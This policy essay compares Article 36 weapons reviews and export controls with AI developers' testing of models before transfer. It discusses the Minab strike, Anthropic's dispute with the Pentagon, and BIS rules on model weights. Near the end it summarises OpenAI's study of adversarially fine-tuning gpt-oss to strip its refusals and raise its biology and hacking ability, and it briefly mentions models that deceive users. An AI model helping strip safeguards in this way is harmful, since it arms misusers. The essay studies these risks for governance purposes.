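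A review covers only the "normal or expected use" of a weapon. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, states need not analyse every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. This limit is sensible for rifles, but for AI models it would exclude much of what developers test for, such as whether a chatbot sold for office work could help a customer make a pathogen.

Many states do not seem to review new weapons. More than 170 have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 article according to which fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Others may do so quietly. The treaty requires states to tell one another about their review procedures but not their findings, which most keep secret. Lawand wrote in 2006 that most American review reports were unclassified and that the public could request them, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017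 that the records were classified because they contained company data and military secrets.

The United States, whose military buys from several of the leading AI developers, has never joined the Protocol. It has reviewed weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy, but does not accept that Article 36 binds countries outside the treaty. Pentagon policy requires a legal review of "weapons or weapons systems" but has no general requirement to review other means of warfare, though military lawyers may advise on them.

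### Do states review weapons made only for export?

The ICRC guide's remark about export is the part of weapons review that most resembles a supplier's duty to evaluate a model before transfer. But there is little sign that states follow it. The nine procedures in the SIPRI compendium mostly begin when a country's own forces or agencies want something:

| Country | What leads to a review | Effect of the finding |
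|---|---|---|
| Belgium | The armed forces study, develop or plan to acquire a weapon | Advisory, but usually followed |
| Germany | A project is new, significantly modified or not yet adopted by the German forces | Binding unless overruled |
| Netherlands | A branch of the forces asks to buy or introduce a weapon | The minister's decision binds the forces |
| New Zealand | The defence force starts considering a weapon, including for trials | Binding |
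| Norway | The defence organisation studies, develops, acquires or approves a weapon | Advisory, with significant weight |
| Sweden | A Swedish authority plans to buy or modify a weapon | Advisory, and open to appeal to the government |
| Switzerland | The defence ministry plans a purchase | It can't buy without a positive finding |
| United Kingdom | A weapon is new or modified for a different use | Formal written legal advice |
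| United States | The Pentagon intends to acquire a weapon | It can't buy unless the weapon meets the legal requirements |

None of the nine entries describes a review of a weapon that a company makes only for foreign customers. The American entry's only mention of exports is that the government can give the foreign buyer some information from a review it has already done. The Belgian and American rules that Lawand cites for the advice to producing states also appear to concern purchases for those countries' own forces. These omissions aren't conclusive, because a government could review exported weapons under another procedure that it did not mention.

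Buchan offers a legal argument that would fill the gap. Article 36 applies when a state studies a weapon with a view to exporting it. When a private company makes a weapon for sale on the open market, Buchan thinks its government "studies" the weapon as soon as it scrutinises it to meet a legal obligation, for instance when deciding whether to grant an export licence. States also have a general duty to ensure respect for the laws of war, which in Buchan's view requires them to stop private companies from supplying weapons that don't comply.

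This is a reasonable reading of the word "study", but Buchan does not give an example of a government that reviews export-only weapons for this reason. People who want AI developers to evaluate models before every transfer can cite the ICRC's guide, but they can point to little equivalent practice by states, and far less than there is for the buyer's duty.

### When a general-purpose model becomes a means of warfare

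Weapons review applies to an AI model only if the model is a weapon, part of one, or a means or method of warfare. Buchan treats a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, and a language model on its own is not such an instrument. Software can still be part of a weapon system if it is integral to the attack. Buchan's example is Israel's Iron Dome, an air defence system whose software identifies an incoming missile, predicts where it will land and determines whether to intercept it, in one continuous process.

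Many military uses of AI leave the decision to a person. Under the definition Buchan adopts, a means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". This includes systems that recommend targets, even when people make the final decisions. Buchan gives the examples of Lavender, which Israel has used to pick out suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which it has used to identify buildings to strike. A system that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not count.

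Some countries' rules extend weapons review beyond weapons themselves. Germany may review dual-use (civilian and military) equipment if its intended use clearly contributes to warfare. Norway requires a legal assessment of systems that support the planning of operations. The US Army's narrower definition includes only weapon system components that have "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A program that recommends targets but doesn't control a weapon would probably fall outside it.

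The same weights of a general-purpose model can be used to draft supply orders or rank targets, so at delivery nobody may have decided whether the model will be a means of warfare. Buchan discusses a similar case, in which a state studies surveillance software for its police and later realises that it would be useful in war. The state must then review the software as soon as it determines that it has a military application. By the same reasoning, a defence ministry that bought a model for office work would have to review it when it decided to connect the model to its targeting system. If the ministry had targeting in mind from the start, it would have to complete the review before signing the contract.

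A later decision of this kind is neither a transfer nor, in the ordinary sense, a first deployment, and the supplier may never hear of it. A rule that depended only on the supplier's tests at delivery would miss it, as would one that depended only on the first day of use, if that first use was harmless.

Because suppliers update models often, it is also unclear when a model counts as "new." Buchan would require another review only after a material change. A military would have to review its network defense software again if it modified the software to pursue attackers into their own networks, but it would not have to review a drone again after making it lighter to save fuel. For a language model, material changes would plausibly include giving it access to a database of targets, allowing it to act without approval, or replacing it with a version that rarely refuses, like the one the Pentagon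 requested from OpenAI. A small correction to the model's formatting would not be material.

Australia has said it will review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, which Buchan considers more than Article 36 requires. For AI the Australian approach seems safer, particularly for systems that continue learning in use, which Buchan acknowledges can develop behaviour that earlier tests did not reveal. The disagreement may matter less in practice if states follow Lawand's advice and review a weapon again whenever new evidence about it emerges.

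Even a willing reviewer may not be able to understand the model. Buchan notes that developers can't always explain why an AI system behaves as it does, so good test results could reflect luck. Training data may be biased or incomplete, and an enemy may tamper with the system or disguise a target to fool it. If technical experts can't satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer may have to restrict it to defensive uses, stable environments or direct human control. Those experts may have to come from the company that built the system, but Article 36 does not oblige the company to help.

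OpenAI's delivery of o3 to Los Alamos would probably not have required a weapons review, even in a country bound by the Protocol. The laboratory used the model mainly for research, and studying how plutonium ages doesn't directly help anyone carry out an attack. Britain and Germany also hold that the Protocol's rules do not apply to nuclear weapons, so either government could give a model to its nuclear weapons scientists without having to conduct an Article 36 review.

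### Claude, Maven and the Minab strike

The US military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026).

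Anthropic knew it was supplying the military, and its contract ruled out certain uses, but it seems to have known much less about particular operations. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Such limited knowledge is roughly what one would expect when a developer supplies one component of a system that another company assembles and a military operates in secret. Any tests Anthropic ran on Claude could not have covered the military's target records.

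It is also unclear whether Anthropic had transferred the model in the strict sense. That depends on whether the company could have switched off the copy of Claude that Maven used, which the press reports do not establish.

On Buchan's reading, the United States would have had to review Maven if it were a party to the Protocol, because the system helps people choose targets. That review would have covered Claude as part of Maven, and replacing Claude with a different model might well have required another review. Under the Pentagon's own narrower policy, a system that recommends targets but leaves the attack to others may not have needed any review. The public does not know whether military lawyers reviewed Maven anyway.

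According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. Testing Claude before Anthropic supplied it could hardly have revealed an out-of-date record about a building in Iran. Reviewers of the whole system in its expected use might have asked how old its records were and required somebody to check recent images before each strike. If outdated records were the main cause, the Minab strike supports testing at deployment more than testing at transfer.

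The supplier could still have helped by testing the model. If tests had shown that it tends to present old information with confidence, or that users under pressure stop checking its answers, the military would have had reason to require an extra check. Suppliers can give customers general findings like these with the model, before anyone has chosen a target.

Much about the strike remains in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) noted that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November. Even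 if Maven did recommend the site, Claude may have had nothing to do with the recommendation, since a targeting system can use several programs. The strike therefore doesn't establish whether Claude failed or worked properly.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When the war began, Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about what the military could use Claude for. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

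Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, drawing on a court's account. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the term within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26, two days before the Minab strike. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

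Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful, holding that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

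Anthropic's prohibitions resemble the conditions a weapons reviewer might attach to an approval. But a weapons reviewer works for the state that will use the weapon, whereas Anthropic was a private company setting conditions for an army. The Pentagon understandably didn't want a supplier to overrule its commanders about lawful operations. Anthropic's concern was also reasonable, because under an "any lawful use" clause the customer decides what is lawful, usually in secret. A use can also be lawful in principle even if the model isn't reliable enough for it.

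A clause that permits any lawful use affects what the supplier should test. Weapons reviewers can consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, but a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use can hardly say it didn't expect its model to help select targets or monitor a population. It would have to test a much wider range of uses before handing over the model, or tell the customer plainly which uses it had not tested.

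In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon thus saw a security risk in the continuing control over a model that AI developers usually present as a safeguard. Other militaries may draw the same conclusion and insist on having the weights on their own machines, with no way for the supplier to change or disable them. Suppliers would then have to find more of a model's problems before delivery, because they could not fix them afterwards.

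The dispute, however, was about which uses Anthropic would permit, not about testing. Anthropic could have tested Claude thoroughly or not at all, whether it accepted every lawful use or kept its prohibitions. A duty to evaluate a model before transfer and give the customer the results would not restrict what a military may do with the model. Governments should find such a duty easier to accept than a supplier's veto, at least until a result is so bad that the developer would have to withhold the model.

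### How far the analogy holds

Weapons reviewers and AI evaluators both try to finish early, but for different reasons. Apart from the treaty's requirement, Lawand's reason for early review is to avoid spending years and a great deal of money on a weapon that turns out to be illegal. If a state discovers the problem late, it can still order its forces not to use the weapon. An AI developer that discovers a problem after transferring a model can't order the recipient not to use it. The case for finishing the evaluation before the transfer is therefore stronger for the developer than for a state that buys a missile.

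The rule that the buyer must do its own review also suits AI models. As at Los Alamos, the supplier understands the model and the buyer understands how it will be used. If each reviewed the part it understood, and the supplier gave its evidence to the buyer before the sale, neither would have to trust the other's conclusions. This would duplicate some work, but the Pentagon already accepts such duplication between its own departments.

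The poor record of weapons review is a reason not to leave all evaluation to recipients. Most governments don't appear to conduct reviews that a treaty has required of them for decades, so it is hard to be confident that hospitals, banks and small defence ministries would test AI models properly on their own. Many would lack the staff. Basic evaluation by the supplier would at least ensure that somebody had examined the model.

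The analogy gives weaker support for placing a duty on suppliers. Lawand derives the duty to review from the fact that states may not use illegal weapons, so a careful state will check what it gives its own forces. This reasoning does not usually apply to AI developers, because they do not fight wars with their models. A supplier's duty therefore needs a justification from outside Article 36. Its superior knowledge of the model seems like a good reason, as does the fact that it has the last chance to keep the model from a dangerous recipient.

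Legality is also a different standard from safety. Buchan stresses that Article 36 does not require a technical review of how well a weapon works or an ethical review of whether anyone should use it. A model that sometimes deceives its users could pass if soldiers could use it lawfully in enough situations, while a reliable, well-behaved model could fail if its only purpose was illegal. Legal reviewers do consider accuracy when errors would kill civilians, but the Dutch usually leave a weapon's general reliability to the officials who buy it.

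Other parts of military procurement come closer to a safety evaluation. Each US military department must have an independent agency that tests weapons in realistic conditions, which the Pentagon regards as prudent practice and not as a requirement of international law. A separate policy aims to reduce failures in autonomous weapons that could lead to unintended attacks. When Boulanin and Verbruggen described it in 2017, senior officials had to approve some of these weapons before formal development and again before the forces received them. This is a useful precedent for requiring tests at more than one point, although the customer again does the checking.

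Misuse is the hardest part of AI safety evaluation to fit into weapons review. Developers test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities because the models are meant to be useful to nearly everyone, and a few people will try to abuse them. A missile is meant to be destructive, so a reviewer learns little by asking whether a criminal could do harm with it. Weapons reviewers also don't have to consider whether a buyer will resell the weapon, lose it to thieves or use it against the buyer's own population. Governments deal with those risks mainly through export controls and the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulate who may receive a weapon.

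## Export controls and end-use rules

Export law regulates the transfer itself. A company that needs an export licence must get it before the item leaves, whether the buyer plans to use the item immediately or store it. Whether the company needs a licence depends on what the item is, who will use it and for what purpose.

Governments use lists to identify which items they control. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each controlled item a classification number, often based on technical properties such as how precisely a machine tool cuts. A listed item can need a licence for export to certain countries even if the buyer is a hospital.

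End-use controls can require a licence for items that are on no control list, depending on how the items will be used. An ordinary industrial pump, for example, needs a licence if the exporter knows that it will go into a chemical weapons plant. These controls matter a good deal for AI because the US list no longer has an entry for model weights.

Export law also usually applies only when something crosses a border. OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos stayed inside the United States, so it was not an ordinary export. However, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A developer that sells weights to a bank in Ohio with an all-American staff still has no duties under export law, however dangerous the model is.

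### How an end-use control works

Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations restricts exports for certain end uses, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It also restricts exports to named organisations. The rules on ordinary military use vary by country. An exporter needs a licence to supply the Chinese military with certain listed items, but needs one to supply the Russian military with any item the regulations cover.

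Most of these controls apply when the exporter knows about the prohibited use. BIS says that "knowledge" in the regulations "encompasses more than positive knowledge". It includes awareness of a high probability of such use, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A developer therefore can't protect itself by not asking what a customer wants the weights for.

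BIS can also notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. If the item is already on its way, the exporter must halt the transfer until it has the licence. This power is much less useful for a file that the customer can download in a few hours than for a crate on a ship.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Article 4 applies to items not on its control list that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military equipment. An exporter needs authorisation if its national authority has informed it of such a use. If the exporter learns of the use on its own, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may also require authorisation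 when an exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

Article 4 defines military use mainly in terms of hardware, such as building the item into listed military equipment. This could cover a model inside a missile's guidance system but probably not one that an embargoed army uses to draft its orders, even though the army might find the second model more useful.

Before selling, an exporter is supposed to look for red flags. BIS's published examples include a customer who won't explain what the product is for, a product that doesn't suit the customer's business, and a shipping agent named as the final destination. A comparable red flag for a model might be a small trading company that employs no engineers but wants its own copy of the weights, with the refusals trained out. An exporter that sees a red flag should inquire further and, if the answers don't resolve its doubts, either hold off or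 apply for a licence.

A licence application identifies the item, everyone involved in the transaction and the intended use. The authorities may also ask for an undertaking in which the end user describes that use and promises not to pass the item on without permission. The EU regulation normally requires such a statement for an individual export authorisation.

American export controls continue to apply to an item after delivery. The recipient may need a new licence to send it to another country or to make a "transfer (in-country)", which means a change of end user *or end use* within the same country. A company that switches a machine from making car parts to making missile parts has made such a transfer, even if the machine stays where it is. A rule about AI models could likewise treat a serious change of use as a new transfer.

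Finally, officials can visit the recipient to check that the item is where it should be. If BIS can't confirm that a company is a legitimate recipient, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts further exports to that company. An inspector can find a machine tool on a factory floor or count the chips in a data centre, but an inspector who finds the server holding a model's weights can't easily tell whether somebody has copied them.

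### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires governments to assess arms exports before authorising them. It covers conventional weapons, their ammunition and their parts, so it does not apply to a language model on its own. The United States has signed but never ratified it. The treaty is still a useful precedent because the duty to assess arises from the transfer, not from a later decision to use the weapons.

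Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty applies to every transfer, including export, import, transit and brokering. According to Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist*, officials check first for a binding UN arms embargo, then for any other treaty that the transfer would violate. They must also refuse the transfer if the state knows, at the time of authorisation, that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

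If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires a broader assessment. Officials consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether someone could use the arms for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, for terrorism or for organised crime. They then look for ways to reduce the risk, such as a joint programme with the buyer. If an "overriding" risk remains, they must refuse the export.

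The meaning of "knowledge" in Article 6 is disputed. On the narrow reading, a state has knowledge only if it is certain or nearly certain that the recipient will commit the crimes. Supporters of this reading cite the law on when one state is complicit in another's wrongdoing, which sets a high standard and requires some shared intention. Control Arms replies that complicity assigns blame for past acts, while Article 6 is meant to prevent future ones. It adds that the negotiators rejected a proposal to ban only transfers made *for the purpose* of helping with such crimes. It argues that "would be used" requires more than "could be used" but less than "will be used", and compares the standard to the level of suspicion that justifies opening a criminal investigation.

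Control Arms is a campaigning coalition, but it seems right about this. A state could rarely be certain that its weapons would be used in crimes before the crimes had started, and by then the weapons would have arrived. A developer that will lose control of a model on delivery is in the same position.

Control Arms also argues that licensing officials must use all the information reasonably available to the state, including what its diplomats have learned. The same principle could apply to a developer, whose sales staff may have heard how a customer plans to use a model when its safety team has not.

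The word "overriding" is no clearer. *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* (Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues, 2016) recounts that several states wanted to replace it with "substantial", while at least one influential state wanted room to arm governments under pressure, or even armed groups, despite the risk of misuse. The final text appears to let a state approve an export if it expects the benefit to peace and security to outweigh the danger. It also only "encourages" a state to reassess an authorisation when new information emerges, which is not enough for a model whose abilities may be discovered months after delivery.

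These words have mattered in court. Geneva Academy's *The Arms Trade and International Law*, which summarises a December 2025 seminar, describes a case about Dutch supplies of F-35 fighter parts to Israel. A court ordered the government to stop direct transfers, but the government kept sending parts to a shared pool in the United States. The Dutch Supreme Court later held that the lower court should have ordered the government to redo its risk assessment instead of making the decision itself. Seminar participants also complained that Britain and other states now read "knowledge" and "overriding" more permissively than they did during the negotiations. A vague threshold does little to restrain a party that applies it while wanting the deal to go ahead, and developers' safety frameworks have much the same problem.

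### The American control on model weights

BIS introduced a specific control on model weights in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule mostly concerned chips, but it also created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the classification covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. Training after the original run also counted towards the total.

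The National Law Review explained that a developer would need a licence to send such weights to any country, with a presumption of approval for a group of allies and a presumption of denial for everyone else. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one of the exceptions, for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, and says that BIS would also impose strict security conditions on weights stored abroad.

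Published weights were exempt because the regulations don't cover published technology. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a further exemption for any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The effective threshold would therefore rise whenever someone published a larger model.

This exemption makes some sense, since requiring a licence for one model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download an equally good one for free. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A closed model trained with less compute on better data might be far more dangerous than the largest published one, and it would still have been exempt.

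The rule's main compliance date was May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, according to the Government Accountability Office's decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The department had told the office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had only begun the rescission process.

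Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes the guidance that the Commerce Department issued with the announcement, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. Under the statement, a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips, or access to them, if it knows that the customer will use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a country such as China. This end-use control applies to the chips before the model exists, so the exporter has to judge the purpose of the training without a model to test.

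On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded the regulations that had implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, noting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced them. The repeal removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The same document created a new end-use control on chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The exporter has to know who the customer is but, except for commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops, no longer has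 to know what the customer will do with the computing power.

The new control also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. The owner or operator must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

In December 2026, an American developer may need a licence to send a very powerful model's weights abroad, depending on the recipient or the intended use, or if BIS has sent it a letter requiring one. It doesn't need a licence merely because the model is very powerful. Export controls on the chips that run the model are much stricter.

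### When access counted as an export

BIS had already used such a letter to restrict models that would stay under their developer's control. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

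Whether this was lawful depends partly on the difference between hosted access and transfer. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a "release" of technology, which export law can control. But a person who sends a prompt to Fable receives only an answer, not the weights. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

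The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory with hosted access can distil the model. The article responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, recover a finished program's source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. It adds that the letter relied on a section about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied to nearly all foreigners.

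On this reading, which seems the better one, export law treats transferring a model's weights as an export, but not providing ordinary hosted access. Congress may change that. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

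### Sending weights to Malaysia

Suppose an American developer wants to install a new closed model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, in a data centre in Malaysia. A Malaysian company owns the site and will run the model for local banks and manufacturers. The developer will not be able to switch the model off, so this is a transfer.

Under the January 2025 rule, the weights would have needed a licence unless an exception applied or somebody had published a model trained with more computing. Malaysia was not among the favoured allies, so BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. Under the rules of December 2026, the developer can send the weights without a licence unless it knows of a prohibited use or recipient, or BIS has informed it that it needs one. If BIS had sent such a letter, the process would look roughly like this:

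| Step | What the developer or BIS would ask | Where the answer would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Which model is it, and has anyone published the weights? | The developer's records |
| Recipient | Who owns the Malaysian company, and is it or its parent on a restricted list? | Company registers and government lists |
| End use | Will any of its customers use the model for weapons or military intelligence? | Contracts and customer lists |
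| Red flags | Why does the company need its own copy when hosted access would do? | The company's explanation, perhaps a visit |
| Undertaking | Will it promise to use the model only for these customers and to keep the weights secure? | A signed statement |
| Re-transfer | Can it send a copy to a sister company in Indonesia, or take on a military customer? | The licence conditions |
| After delivery | Is the model still on the same servers, and who has been using it? | An inspection and access logs, if the company kept any |

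Since November, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, which it considers one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Exports are exempt if the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS might therefore refuse a licence for the data centre's chips even if it had no general objection to the weights.

A careful official could learn a lot about the Malaysian company, its owners and its customers from these steps, but the steps don't require anyone to test the model. The official could approve the export without knowing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, whether it deceives its users, or how easily the company could remove the model's refusals.

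Export officials have seldom needed to test what a product can do, because they can usually tell from its specifications, such as a pump's flow rate or a chip's processing speed. A model's size and training computation are also easy to write down, but they don't show its dangerous abilities. The 2025 rule went slightly further. According to ArentFox Schiff, a developer deciding whether its model was exempt could rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. But the exemption still depended on how the model's training computation compared with that of published models.

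The Fable and Mythos episode did involve some testing. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But these safeguards applied to a hosted model, and a filter on Anthropic's servers would not be included if the weights were transferred to Malaysia.

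Checks on the recipient and tests of the model could support each other. Officials could worry less about who received a model if tests showed it was no use for weapons work. If tests showed it was useful for that work, they would need more than a signed promise from a company that BIS had never visited. Weapons review under Article 36 is closer to the model testing that this process lacks, because the reviewer has to examine the weapon.

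Relying on licences alone is also risky. Geneva Academy reports that arms companies often use a valid export licence to shield themselves from criminal liability, and argue that state licensing relieves them of any duty to assess risks themselves. An AI developer with a licence for its Malaysian customer could make the same argument about safety testing, even though the officials who granted the licence had never tested the model.

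### When the recipient already has a copy

These promises are harder to enforce after delivery. The best-known case involves Meta's open-weight Llama models, whose licence bans military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at a People's Liberation Army academy, had used an early Llama model to build a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy.

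Meta could do little more than object, because enforcing the licence would have required a court able to make a Chinese military institute stop. Export regulations do not cover published weights, so there was also no export licence whose conditions BIS could enforce. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the episode that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern for governance than legal restrictions on their use.

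That seems right for open-weight release, but Meta's position was unusually weak because it had not chosen the researchers, checked who they were or had them sign anything. An article in Just Security argues that requiring developers to check everyone who wants an open model would defeat the purpose of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. If so, undertakings from recipients can't solve the problem for published models.

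A private customer is in a different position. The Malaysian company has a known address, directors who may want to travel, and a business that depends on American chips. If it broke its undertaking, BIS could put it on the Entity List, which would cut it off from many American products. The November chip rule relies on the same kind of pressure. Data centres that ignore the new requirement risk "future export restrictions", and countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions. A developer could also refuse to supply its next model, which is a serious penalty while models are improving quickly. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

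Undertakings therefore probably deter an identifiable company from openly reselling a model or taking on a forbidden customer. They are less likely to deter a breach that nobody would discover, such as a private copy or a few weeks of fine-tuning on an isolated machine. They may also fail with governments. French officials have argued that arms sales give France influence over its customers, but the participants in the Geneva seminar thought that sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not let France moderate their conduct of the war in Yemen. A defence ministry with its own copy of a model would have even less reason to listen to the company that supplied it.

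A recipient that keeps every promise can still cause harm if neither side knew, when they signed, what the model could do. The Malaysian company might connect the model to its customers' networks, as the licence allows, and only then find out that the model can break into them.

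## What a test before transfer can show about later use

A test before delivery might have warned the Malaysian company that its model could break into its customers' networks, depending on how closely the model the supplier tested resembles the one the company runs. The company may retrain the model, so that the supplier's results describe a model no longer in use. It may leave the weights alone but connect the model to tools or documents the supplier didn't test it with. Or it may use the unchanged model in a setting the supplier didn't foresee, such as another language or kind of task.

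Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can't retrain a model without its weights. The evidence should also apply to private deliveries, since a customer who can read the weights can make the same changes.

### Testing the most dangerous version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous a skilled recipient could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipient that has expert staff, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. OpenAI took the role of this recipient, using its own best training methods.

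The researchers made a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They gave one version further training in biology with a web browser, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The retraining made a large difference on some biology tests. On one set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Both scores were accurate, but a customer who saw only the zero would not have known what the weights could do.

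The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it led by one point. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Retraining hardly improved the model's cybersecurity performance. The gains on professional-level puzzles were within the margin of error, and no model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. An ordinary test of the released model would therefore have been nearly as good a guide to hacking ability as the expensive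 test of the retrained one, but OpenAI had to run both to find that out.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an adversary could raise the model to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even strong retraining did not raise it that far. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

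OpenAI did not retrain the competing models, so it probably underestimated them. This errs on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The bigger problem is that every developer can make the same comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to dangerous levels of capability without any single release looking like a large step.

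The researchers also admit that they may not have found the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, and a recipient might gain more by teaching the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. The study went further than most developers do, but these limits affect how widely its results apply. The results are probably a good guide to what a bank or the Malaysian company could do with the weights, but a worse guide to what a government laboratory with classified data could do.

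### Removing the knowledge before training

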